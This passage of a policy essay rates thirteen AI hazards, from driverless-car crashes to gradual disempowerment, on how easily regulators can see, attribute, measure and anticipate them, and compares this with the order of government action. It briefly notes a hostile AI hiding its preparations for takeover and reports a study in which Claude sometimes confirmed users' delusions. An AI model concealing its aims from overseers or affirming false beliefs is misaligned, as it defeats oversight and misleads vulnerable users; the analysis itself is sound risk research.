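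The competition is public. In the same month, OpenAI published a revised safety framework under which it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect similar pressure on companies that merely use AI, because a company that has people closely supervise every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Outsiders rarely see which checks a company has skipped because of this pressure, so visibility is 2.

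It is hard to blame any one company for a structural risk when each can truthfully say that slowing down alone would have achieved little. Suppose five developers each release a model in a hurry, and each release has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster that proper testing would have prevented. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer tests properly and the other four don't, the chance is still 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, and it could be higher if customers leave the careful developer for its faster rivals.

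After a disaster, investigators could probably trace the model to one of the five companies, and a court could punish that company. That would attribute the accident, as with the Uber crash, but leave the other four under the same competitive pressure. Companies often say they would slow down if their competitors did, and it is hard to tell which ones mean it.

The problem is worse between states because there is no court, and treaties depend on each side being able to check on the other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts developed equipment that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument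 can reveal what an AI model in a data centre will do. Private companies also lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons, so a government may be unable to promise restraint on its industry's behalf.

Regulators have no agreed way to measure haste. They could count days of testing or the share of staff who work on safety, but a company could improve either number without becoming more careful, so measurability scores 1. Warning time also scores 1 because the response is so slow, even though the race has been obvious for years. The talks that led to the 1987 treaty began in 1981. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI may change so quickly that negotiators end up discussing outdated systems. A national regulator could impose domestic testing rules much sooner, but would then have to explain why foreign developers needn't follow them.

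### Concentration of power

A general who used AI to stage a coup would be misusing it, and everybody would know who to blame. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how power could also concentrate without anyone trying to seize it. Once AI does most of the work, income goes to the people who own the AI and the machines it runs on. Governments have less reason to look after citizens whose labour and taxes they no longer need. The owners and officials may simply let this happen.

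Some of the conditions that contribute to structural risks are already easy to see. Irwin and colleagues observe that a handful of rich countries have most of the advanced chips, and that nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. Economists have a standard measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. American regulators call a market highly concentrated if the index is above 1,800. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses the index among other calculations and concludes that many parts of the shift towards AI are already measurable, though it doesn't estimate AI's effect on employment or inequality.

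The index depends heavily on how one defines the market. If ten companies each sell legal software to 10% of customers, the index is 10 × 10² = 1,000, which suggests healthy competition. But if all ten rent the same AI model from one supplier, the index for the model market is 100² = 10,000, the highest possible. Neither number measures that supplier's influence over the government. Measurability and visibility both score 2.

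Attributability is 1 because a company that grows dominant through a better model and computers that are cheaper to run has usually broken no law, and if it had held back, another company would probably have taken its place. Courts can sometimes identify a culprit, because the law against monopolies prohibits particular conduct, such as paying to be the default search engine. The US Justice Department sued Google in 2020 over its dominance in online search. A judge ruled in 2024 that the company had maintained its monopoly illegally, and chose the remedies in 2025.

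Warning time gets a 2. The Google case took almost five years from lawsuit to remedy. Governments may have longer than that, since the build-up is visible and they can still tax companies or break them up. Nobody knows how long they will keep that power once those companies are among their main sources of revenue.

### How could people lose influence without anyone taking it?

Concentrated power still leaves some people in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could continue until nobody is. They argue that this could happen without a system that plots against people, or even a sudden jump in what AI can do.

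"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with why institutions serve people. One reason is that people can vote, strike and take their money elsewhere. Another, easier to overlook, is that institutions depend on people to function. Wages have made up around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. A company that sells coffee needs workers to make it and customers with wages to buy it, so people get coffee even if nobody in the business cares about them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Ideas also spread through people, so a creed that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it.

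AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved into others, but AI may be able to do those as well. People would then train less for work they expected AI to take, which would make it still more likely that AI took it. This would happen gradually, so a regulator would have no single event to respond to. No one company would cause a disaster by replacing its accounts department, even if thousands of others had already done the same.

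Each replacement is also sensible for whoever makes it. A manager who hands the accounts to AI saves money. A ministry that lets AI assess planning applications clears its backlog, and a lonely person may find a chatbot more patient than anyone they know. Those who hold out fall behind. So there is no culprit either, and no bad decision for an inspector to identify.

Meanwhile, much of life may get better. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption, more efficient services and a fast-growing economy. They compare the possible future of human culture with the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states they live in. A regulator who tracked waiting times, complaints and growth would see all of them improve.

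Oil states are a partial precedent, since their governments are funded by oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. Irwin and colleagues say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, but the real situation there illustrates the argument better, because most Saudis are fairly well off and pay no income tax, and they can't vote their government out. Norway is a counterexample, since it has a great deal of oil money and has remained thoroughly democratic. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens, at least if most people still work and pay tax.

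Protecting people from AI's effects in one part of society can weaken the checks they rely on in another. Suppose that wages collapse, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves poverty, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Or suppose the government regulates AI-made entertainment and news to protect the public from manipulation. It then has more control over what voters hear, which could make it harder for them to check the state. AI companies can also use their wealth to influence both the government and voters. Each remedy may look like a success to the department in charge of it, because the loss is visible only to someone who watches the economy, culture and politics together, and no regulator has that job.

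In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but no longer control how society develops. In the worse one, they can't compete with AI for land and energy and eventually struggle to meet basic needs, which is why Kulveit and colleagues regard the process as an existential risk. They also warn that it may cause kinds of harm that are hard to recognise in advance. Culture shapes what people want, so a generation that grew up with AI making most decisions might not miss making them, in which case researchers could not detect the loss by surveying how satisfied people were.

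### Could an indicator separate help from displacement?

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the hazard they describe is hard to detect, and they propose several indicators to measure. They say that research is still needed on how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Three of their indicators show how difficult this distinction is to make.

One measure is AI's share of GDP, but it doesn't show whether AI is assisting people or replacing them. Two accountancy firms might each earn $10 million a year and spend $2 million of it on AI. One has kept all its accountants, who now also serve small shops that couldn't afford them before. The other has dismissed most of its accountants, and the partners sign whatever the AI produces. AI's share is 20% in both. Spending is also a poor guide to how much AI does, because if the price halves and a firm uses twice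 as much, the share stays the same. Counting tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill for, would avoid that problem, but Irwin and colleagues point out that the same sentence contains different numbers of tokens in different models and languages.

Another indicator is the share of major corporate decisions that are made primarily by AI. "Primarily" is hard to judge, because a person can approve every decision without really making any. Suppose officials in each of two ministries review 1,000 AI recommendations and reject 40, and an audit later finds that 40 of the recommendations in each ministry were bad. Officials in the first ministry had rejected 38 of the bad ones, while those in the second had rejected only four, along with 36 good ones. Only the first ministry's officials are in control, but the two ministries have the same rejection rate.

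The share of bad recommendations that people catch is therefore a much better measure than the share of all recommendations they approve. At least for now, it separates help from displacement. But it requires auditors who can recognise bad advice without relying on AI, and they will be harder to find if AI surpasses every auditor's knowledge.

The complexity of legislation is the weakest of the three. It is meant to show whether people can still understand the law. The US Code of Federal Regulations grew from about 23,000 pages in 1960 to more than 180,000 by 2020, almost entirely without AI, so a further rise would prove little about AI's effect. AI can also make a complicated law easier to follow by explaining it to the people it affects. And legislators could pass a short, clear law that none of them had thought about.

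*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a more systematic measure for culture. Its index combines four scores: how much of what people watch and read is mainly human work, how far people rather than algorithms choose what gets distributed, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. It is a weighted average,

C-HII = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + w₃π₃ + w₄π₄,

where the π terms are the scores and the weights w add up to 1.

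An average can hide a very low score. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 for production, 0.1 for selection and 0.7 for the other two gets the same 0.6 as a country that scores 0.6 on everything, although algorithms in the first country decide almost everything that people see. Each country would also choose weights to suit its own priorities, so the totals would not be comparable. The separate scores might still be useful if a country published them every year. No country does, and gradual disempowerment scores 1 for measurability.

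### What 1.5 million conversations can show

The largest study of disempowerment so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. It defined people as disempowered to the extent that they believed false things, made value judgements that were not really their own, or acted against their own values. Since a transcript rarely shows what somebody values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe".

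About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality. In these, Claude typically confirmed a delusion, such as a belief that relatives and intelligence agencies were stalking the user. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. The other kinds of severe distortion were rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

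The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users approved of the conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. Approval was also above average when users had evidently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Users therefore gave lower ratings when they had noticed harm, but a company that relied on ratings would miss the rest and might even train its models to cause more of it.

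This is useful evidence that people can like what disempowers them, one of the less obvious steps in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. It doesn't measure whether humans are losing control of institutions. Privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts, and they excluded purely technical uses of AI from the start, which would include much of the routine work through which AI might replace office workers.

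The study's definition of disempowerment also excludes the loss of a skill, unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Somebody who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. This is reasonable for one person, but it can miss a loss to an institution. A minister might use Claude every day, understand its advice and agree with it, while her department loses the last officials who could do the work without it. None of her conversations would count as a problem under the study's method. Conversely, thousands of people could get bad relationship advice from a chatbot in a country whose institutions worked very well.

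Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, and the people in them have stopped exercising their own judgement, then important work will drift away from human values. This hypothesis is plausible, but testing it would require a study of organisations.

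### Is the danger hidden, or is the case weak?

To a regulator, a structural risk with no single event, no clear culprit and no agreed measure looks the same as a risk that doesn't exist.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios are less plausible than they seem because they include only the feedback that makes things worse. They treat people as onlookers, but people who feel threatened by a technology organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes it less likely that the same gradual decline will happen worldwide.

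Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to say that AI-powered surveillance and policing could suppress it. Jedlička is right that this discussion is thin. Resistance also matters for legibility, even when it fails. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, but nobody in government could overlook them. If gradual disempowerment provoked strikes, riots or even angry local votes like those against American data centres in 2026, it would no longer deserve the lowest score for visibility.

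The reply to Jedlička's objection is that people have mostly resisted losses they could feel, such as lower wages or higher bills, and are unlikely to resist better services and a patient chatbot. His objection therefore seems strong against the economic part of the argument and weaker against the cultural part. He also concedes that some risks become legible only once they are deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and climate change.

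*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic argument more directly. It argues that if AI did all the work, people would lose their wages but would, by default, still own the AI. AI could supply most of the culture, but people would have the money and decide what to buy. The leaders of the main AI companies and countries would be few enough to coordinate and would have a strong incentive to keep control. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

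Kulveit and colleagues give a partial answer with the example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost its power to industrialists. The example shows that ownership is not enough to keep a particular group in charge. But because the industrialists were also people, it is better evidence that power can shift among people than that all people can lose it. The published arguments are considerably more convincing for the early steps, in which most people lose economic and political leverage, than for the last step, in which everyone loses power.

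The lack of visible signs is weak evidence against the theory and no evidence for it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the process is under way. If it were, there would be a 95% chance of seeing nothing conclusive at this stage, and if it weren't, the chance would be 99%. Having seen nothing conclusive, the regulator should lower the estimate only to about 9.6%. Belief in the danger therefore has to rest on the mechanism, and if the mechanism is doubtful, the low scores may just reflect a weak case. The scores here describe how hard the hazard would be to recognise if it were real, and they aren't a reason to think it more likely.

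The theory makes testable predictions. If AI did a large part of the work and labour's share of income stayed near 60%, that would be strong evidence against the economic step. If governments that drew most of their revenue from AI companies still spent as much on schools and lost elections as often as before, that would be strong evidence against the political step.

Waiting for those results works only if people recognise the problem in time, which is doubtful without an agreed indicator. The institutions that would have to respond are also the ones whose independence is in question. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends something close to waiting, on the grounds that a gradual problem will be easier to understand and fix once it has begun. Warning time scores 1, but it could reach 3 if the sceptics are right that people will notice early and still have the power to act.

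Even before the argument is settled, a government could have a ministry switch off its AI systems for a few days each year and record which decisions the staff could still make, how long they took and how many they got wrong. If the sceptics are right, the exercise would slow the ministry's service for a few days. If the staff did worse every year, the government would have its first direct measurement of whether it could take those decisions back.

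## How do the risks compare when rated side by side?

Of the thirteen hazards, driverless-car crashes are the easiest for a national regulator to recognise and gradual disempowerment is the hardest. Between these two, the totals for the four kinds of risk overlap. For example, the misbehaviour of current AI models has a higher total than two of the four misuse hazards.

| Hazard | Kind | Visibility | Attributability | Measurability | Warning time | Total | Lowest |
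|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crashes | Accident | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Deepfake fraud | Misuse | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Sexual deepfakes | Misuse | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Misbehaviour of current models | Misalignment | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| AI-assisted biological weapons | Misuse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Misuse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
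| Chatbot harm to vulnerable people | Accident | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Errors and bias in automated decisions | Accident | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Job displacement | Structural | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Concentration of power | Structural | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Takeover by misaligned systems | Misalignment | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Competition that rewards haste | Structural | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
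| Gradual disempowerment | Structural | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Totals range from 4 to 12. Adding the scores treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which may well be wrong, so a one-point difference between two hazards means little.

### Deepfake fraud against gradual disempowerment

Deepfake fraud is six points ahead of gradual disempowerment, and four of the six come from visibility and warning time.

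Fraud scores 3 on visibility and gradual disempowerment scores 1. Someone who pays a fraudster soon notices the money is gone. Gradual disempowerment has no such moment, and Kulveit and colleagues think strong growth could hide the shift in economic power.

The attributability ratings are closer, at 2 against 1. A fraud has a culprit, but the first person investigators identify may be someone else. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the annual report of its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes an elderly buyer in Missouri who received a fake email about a property purchase, telling them to wire more than $1.3 million. The FBI had the receiving account frozen, then learned that its owner was also a victim. The fraudsters had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The report doesn't mention AI in this case, but a fraud that used a cloned voice could also lead investigators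 to another victim first.

Gradual disempowerment can be traced to many people who are each doing something ordinary. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have a reason to oppose some regulation, that states compete over AI research, and that some people want to reduce the stigma against close relationships with AI. A regulator could name all of them, but stopping any one would make little difference.

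Measurability is also 2 against 1. Fraud losses can be measured in money, but the share that involves AI is uncertain. The FBI attributes just over $30 million of losses in 2025 to AI-related "business email compromise", in which criminals pose as a company's managers or suppliers. This category is the closest to the Arup case, and the national total is only slightly more than Arup alone lost. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to calls that used the cloned voice of a relative in distress. Reported losses to AI-related investment scams were $632 million, only about 7% of all investment scam losses. The FBI takes this low share as evidence that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be right, but the share would also be low if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

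Researchers haven't agreed on a unit for disempowerment, even for a single person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets four requirements for a measure of human power. The measure should not depend on a guess about what people want, it should count control and not luck, its values of zero and one should have a clear meaning, and it should show how much power a person has lost.

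One well-known measure, POWER, is the average success someone could achieve across a range of possible goals. It fails the first two requirements, because a researcher has to assume how likely each goal is, and because somebody who gets rich whatever they do would score highly without controlling anything. Another measure, empowerment, is how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. It avoids both problems but ignores what the person wants, so it can't show how much of their ability to get what they care about has been lost. A measure for whole institutions would have to solve these problems and then combine the results for millions of people.

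Deepfake fraud scores 3 on warning time, partly because a quick response can undo some of the damage. A month after the Missouri case, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the account the FBI had frozen in that case. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the city's bank recalled the money.

Gradual disempowerment scores 1, and this is one of the least certain scores in the table. Kulveit and colleagues say that research is still needed on the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, and tests rates from 3% to 15%. An institution would take about 23 years to lose half its capacity at 3% a year, and about four years at 15%. If losing half were the point of no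 return, a law that took five years might come in time at the 3% rate but would be too late at 15%.

Even that range may be too narrow. The paper takes its rates from research on outsourcing and reliance on AI, and one study it cites found that people lost 10% to 15% of a skill per month, which would compound to more than 70% a year. How fast one person loses a skill is a poor guide to how fast a ministry declines, so the true rate could be far from any of these figures.

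A slow change can also produce its first clear sign very late. Chin compares a gradual loss of control with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American share prices. The move to automated trading had taken years. Share prices rebounded within half an hour, but a government that had lost the staff to run its own services might not recover so easily.

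### Two ways to rank the hazards

Ranking by total score assumes that strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another, while ranking by lowest score assumes that it doesn't. The second method resembles Liebig's law of the minimum in farming, under which a crop's scarcest nutrient limits its growth.

Ranking by lowest score instead of by average can reverse the order. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) scores ten imaginary countries from 0 to 1 on carbon emissions, material use, life expectancy, education and income. Country C scores zero on both environmental measures and well on the rest, for an average of 0.47. Country J is mediocre or poor on everything and averages 0.44. C ranks above J by average but below it by lowest score, which is 0 for C and 0.19 for J.

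No pair of the thirteen AI hazards changes order in this way. Every hazard with a lowest score of 2 or more has a total of at least 8, and every hazard with a lowest score of 1 has a total of 7 or less. The gaps between hazards do change. Biological weapons score 2 on every criterion, which places them fifth by total but joint second by lowest score. The capability is testable but may give little warning, and a warning score of 1 would put biological weapons in the bottom group.

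Job displacement ranks joint sixth both by total and by lowest score, but the hazards it ties with differ. By total, it is level with cyberattacks and three points above gradual disempowerment. By lowest score, it is level with gradual disempowerment because neither has a culprit, and the good data on employment doesn't affect its rank. Errors in automated decisions also total 7, but they have two scores of 1, while the other hazards with that total have only one. If the second-lowest score broke the ties, these errors would fall to tenth.

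Each rule implies a view of how governments come to act. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) describes policymakers as combining many signals into an "implicit index", a weighted average that they may never write down. If governments work like this, the total is the better guide, and a hazard with no culprit can still get attention because it is visible and easy to count. The weights needn't be equal. If visibility counts double, the first five hazards keep their order except that deepfake fraud moves ahead of sexual deepfakes, and errors in automated decisions again fall to tenth.

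However, Jones and Baumgartner also give evidence that governments don't weigh signals this smoothly. If decisions were based on a steady average of many signals, the changes they produce should follow a bell curve. In American federal budgets from 1947 to 2003, most yearly changes were tiny, but there were far more huge ones than you'd expect from a bell curve. Policymakers seem to neglect a subject for years and then react to it abruptly. For example, they had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of abused prisoners appeared. A single vivid event could likewise move an AI hazard up a government's list faster than you'd expect from its total.

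The lowest-score rule assumes that one weak point is enough to block action. An official who wants a new law has to notice the harm, find somebody to regulate, show how large the problem is and do all this in time. *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999) is a partial precedent, because it sorts risks into six classes according to their extreme qualities. It classifies electromagnetic fields, for instance, by the public alarm they cause, although experts rate both the probability and the damage as low.

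The lowest-score rule seems too strict as a general description of how governments behave. A missing culprit doesn't always prevent action, as Britain showed in 2020 when its furlough scheme replaced lost wages without waiting for anyone to blame. The rule is more convincing for warning time, because good statistics and a known culprit can't make up for a response that comes too late. The total score is therefore probably the better guide to whether a government will act, while the warning score is the better guide to whether it will act in time.

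### How much does the kind of risk matter?

The kind of risk predicts legibility less well than one might expect.

| Average score | Visibility | Attributability | Measurability | Warning time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 8.75 |
| Accidents | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.67 |
| Misalignment | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 7.00 |
| Structural risks | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 5.75 |

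The average totals for the four kinds of risk differ by at most three points. The highest and lowest totals within each kind are at least as far apart, with a gap of three points for misuse and for structural risks, four for misalignment and five for accidents. Differences between the kinds account for about 38% of the variation in the totals, measured by squared distance from the average. Even if the thirteen hazards were sorted at random into four groups of the same sizes, differences between the groups would account for 25% on average.

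The kinds of risk differ most clearly in attributability. They account for 76% of the variation in attributability but only about 19% of the variation in each of the other criteria, which is less than random groups would account for. Most of this difference comes from the definition of a structural risk. Without attributability, structural risks average 4.75 out of 9, slightly more than the 4.5 for misalignment, and job displacement scores the same as biological weapons and the misbehaviour of current models.

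Ten of the thirteen hazards have the same score for visibility and warning time. The scores overlap because warning time starts only when the regulator sees a convincing sign of the hazard, so the total partly counts the same weakness twice. One exception is sexual deepfakes, which gave years of warning although many victims never see the images. The other two are cyberattacks and competition between developers, which are fairly visible, but the response to them is too slow.

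Visibility and attributability have the same rating for only five hazards, so a government that gets better at noticing harm won't necessarily get better at finding out who is responsible.

### Which results survive if some scores are wrong?

Eight of the scores are especially doubtful. Seven are the warning-time scores for biological weapons, chatbot harm, current models, takeover, job displacement, concentration of power and gradual disempowerment. The eighth is the attributability score for sexual deepfakes, which only just qualified for a 3. If each score can stay the same or move one point up or down within the scale, there are 1,944 possible combinations.

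Ranked by total, driverless-car crashes come first in all of them, and deepfake fraud is always second or joint second. Gradual disempowerment is always last or joint last. Takeover, competition that rewards haste and gradual disempowerment never rank above any of the other ten risks, though takeover can tie with some of them.

The order in the middle is much less reliable. Biological weapons can rank anywhere from joint third to joint eighth, and job displacement anywhere from joint fourth to tenth, so the difference between the two is not a sound basis for policy.

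When hazards are ranked by their lowest score, biological weapons and current models each fall into the bottom group if their warning-time score drops to 1. The eight hazards already in that group stay there, because each has at least one score of 1 that the test doesn't change. Across all 1,944 combinations, the two rules never rank two hazards in opposite orders.

The rating for gradual disempowerment could be off by more than one point. If Jedlička is right that people would resist, and they did so in time, its visibility might be 2 and its warning time 3. Its total would then be 7, the same as job displacement, although its lowest score would still be 1.

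### Do Chin's dimensions predict low legibility?

Chin describes six catastrophic AI risks along seven dimensions, chosen to help match risks with remedies. Intent is whether somebody means to do harm. Competency is whether the AI does something harmful well or fails at something useful. Entity is whether the danger comes from people, AI or both, and polarity is whether it comes from one agent or several interacting. Linearity is whether causes lead to harm step by step or through feedback and cascades. Reach is whether the harm extends to people outside the activity, and order is whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect.

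Five of Chin's risks have a rough counterpart among the thirteen hazards. (The sixth is environmental damage from the energy that AI uses.)

| Chin's risk | Closest hazard | Total | Intent | Polarity | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | 8 | Intentional | Single agent | Linear |
| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | 7 | Intentional | Single agent | Linear |
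| Sudden loss of control | Takeover | 5 | Variable | Single agent | Linear |
| Geopolitical risk | Competition that rewards haste | 5 | Unintentional | Variable | Non-linear |
| Gradual loss of control | Gradual disempowerment | 4 | Unintentional | Several agents | Non-linear |

The two intentional harms have the highest totals of these five cases, so intent looks like an excellent predictor of legibility. But Chin considers only catastrophes, and driverless car crashes, which nobody intends, are the most legible hazard.

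Linearity predicts the totals better across the full set. Chin notes that researchers often describe non-linear risks as structural, and none of the four structural hazards has a total above 7, while the other nine average 8.3. Polarity gives similar predictions, because Chin defines the multi-agent case partly by the impossibility of tracing the harm to a single agent, which is almost what low attributability means.

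The other four dimensions help little in comparing the risks. Chin's text and summary table give different ratings for the competency and order of a gradual loss of control, and the entity is "variable" for three of the five risks. Reach is hard to interpret because Chin counts the harm from a biological weapon as confined to those directly involved, although most victims would have had nothing to do with it.

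A regulator can miss a danger even when it follows a linear path. Chin describes cyber offence and sudden loss of control in the same way on five of the seven dimensions, but sudden loss of control has a lower total because a hostile system would have a reason to hide its preparations. None of the seven dimensions covers concealment or delay.

Klinke and Renn included delay among their eight criteria. They named one of their classes after Cassandra, the Trojan prophetess whom nobody believed, because a long wait between cause and damage creates a false impression of safety. The class is for risks whose probability and damage experts already know to be high. Gradual disempowerment also has a long delay, but it doesn't quite fit the class because its probability is too uncertain.

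### Do the scores describe the risks or the instruments?

A low score for measurability partly reflects the lack of the right instrument. The FBI, for example, first gave a separate total for AI-related complaints in a report published on 6 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. It produced this total by changing how it sorted complaints, so measurability improved even if the frauds themselves stayed the same.

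Something similar may be starting for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues found that, in conversations users had rated, signs of Claude's users actually adopting distorted beliefs had increased markedly since June 2025. If other companies published the same measure, regulators could compare the companies and track the trend, though only for individual users, not institutions.

Better instruments could in principle raise visibility and measurability for every hazard. They could also lengthen the warning by giving regulators convincing evidence earlier. If all three scores rose to 3 for the structural risks, each risk would total 10, as high as deepfake fraud does now. Each would still score 1 for attributability, because better data can't identify a culprit when there isn't one. For example, a perfect record of every hiring decision might show that a million people had lost their jobs because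 of AI and that no single employer could have prevented it.

Data can sometimes show that a particular actor caused a harm that seemed structural. If investigators found that one company's illegal conduct had caused most of a concentration of power, that part of the problem would no longer be structural. A legislature can also make somebody responsible without proving that they caused the harm, for instance by funding retraining with a tax on every company that uses AI. But assigning responsibility this way is itself government action, so it can't explain why the government acted in the first place.

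The objection therefore matters most for hazards with a single low score that somebody could raise. Chatbot harm scores 1 only on measurability, so an agreed way to count it would lift it out of the bottom group. Cyberattacks score 1 only on warning time, and would leave the group if organisations fixed known weaknesses faster. Job displacement and concentration of power also score 1 only once, but on attributability.

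## Which AI risks have governments acted on first, and does legibility explain the order?

Governments have mostly acted first on the AI hazards that are easiest to recognise, but legibility doesn't explain two cases. Laws on automated decisions came early even though the harm is hard to see, and a better explanation is that governments had older laws they could extend. Rules that cover an AI takeover came before anything like a takeover had happened, probably in large part because AI companies had to do so little to comply.

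### Why might legibility matter, and what else could?

Victims can organise only if they know what happened to them. In October 2023 a classmate made fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. Berry and her mother took the case to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced a bill on such images the following June. By contrast, Dutch parents whose benefits stopped because of a hidden risk score had no reason to look for each other. A striking event also gives politicians a reason to act on a subject now instead of next year. Courts need a defendant before they can hear a case, and officials need a number to write into a rule.

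There are at least four rival explanations. The first is that governments act where they already have a suitable law or regulator. If so, we would expect them to act early whenever an existing law needs only a small extension, even if few people can see the harm.

Cost to industry may also explain the order in which governments act on AI risks. If so, early laws should make companies publish documents and report incidents, while proposals that make them delay products or pay damages should fail. If national-security interest explains the order, governments should act early on weapons and foreign rivals, whether or not anyone has been harmed, and resist any limit on their own forces. If lobbying explains it, laws should come late, or lose their strictest provisions, when a rich industry opposes them.

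### What came first?

For each hazard, the table lists an early measure from the United States or the European Union that is binding, still in force and aimed specifically at that hazard.

| Hazard | Total score | Early binding measure | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crashes | 12 | California makes companies that test driverless cars report collisions | September 2014 |
| Errors and bias in automated decisions | 7 | EU data-protection law restricts decisions made by machine alone | May 2018 |
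| Sexual deepfakes | 10 | Virginia extends its law on intimate images to fakes | July 2019 |
| Deepfake fraud | 10 | US communications regulator applies a 1991 law on automated calls to AI voices | February 2024 |
| Misbehaviour of current models | 9 | EU duties on the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| AI-assisted biological weapons | 8 | The same EU duties | August 2025 |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | 7 | The same EU duties | August 2025 |
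| Takeover by misaligned systems | 5 | The same EU duties | August 2025 |
| Chatbot harm to vulnerable people | 7 | New York law on AI companions | November 2025 |
| Job displacement | 7 | None | |
| Concentration of power | 7 | None | |
| Competition that rewards haste | 5 | None | |
| Gradual disempowerment | 4 | None | |

Counting "none" as later than any date, 55 pairs of hazards differ in both total legibility score and date of government action. In 48 of these pairs, governments acted on the more legible hazard first. If legibility made no difference, we would expect this in about half of them. All seven exceptions involve either automated decisions, which governments acted on earlier than expected from their score, or the risk of a takeover, which governments acted on before some more legible hazards.

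This is a rough check, because someone else could reasonably choose different first measures. For example, the table leaves out President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Including the order would put four hazards ahead of deepfake fraud and reduce the 48 pairs to 44.

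The laws may also have caused some of the high scores. Driverless-car crashes score 3 for measurability largely because regulators made companies report them. But if crashes scored 1 for measurability instead, their total would be 10, tied with the two deepfake hazards, and the same seven exceptions would remain.

The four hazards without a government measure are the four structural risks, which all score 1 for attributability. That fits the idea that governments need somebody to hold responsible. But there is also no obvious older law to extend to these risks, and serious action against them would be expensive for the industry, so the table can't show which obstacle matters most.

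### Old laws made new action easier

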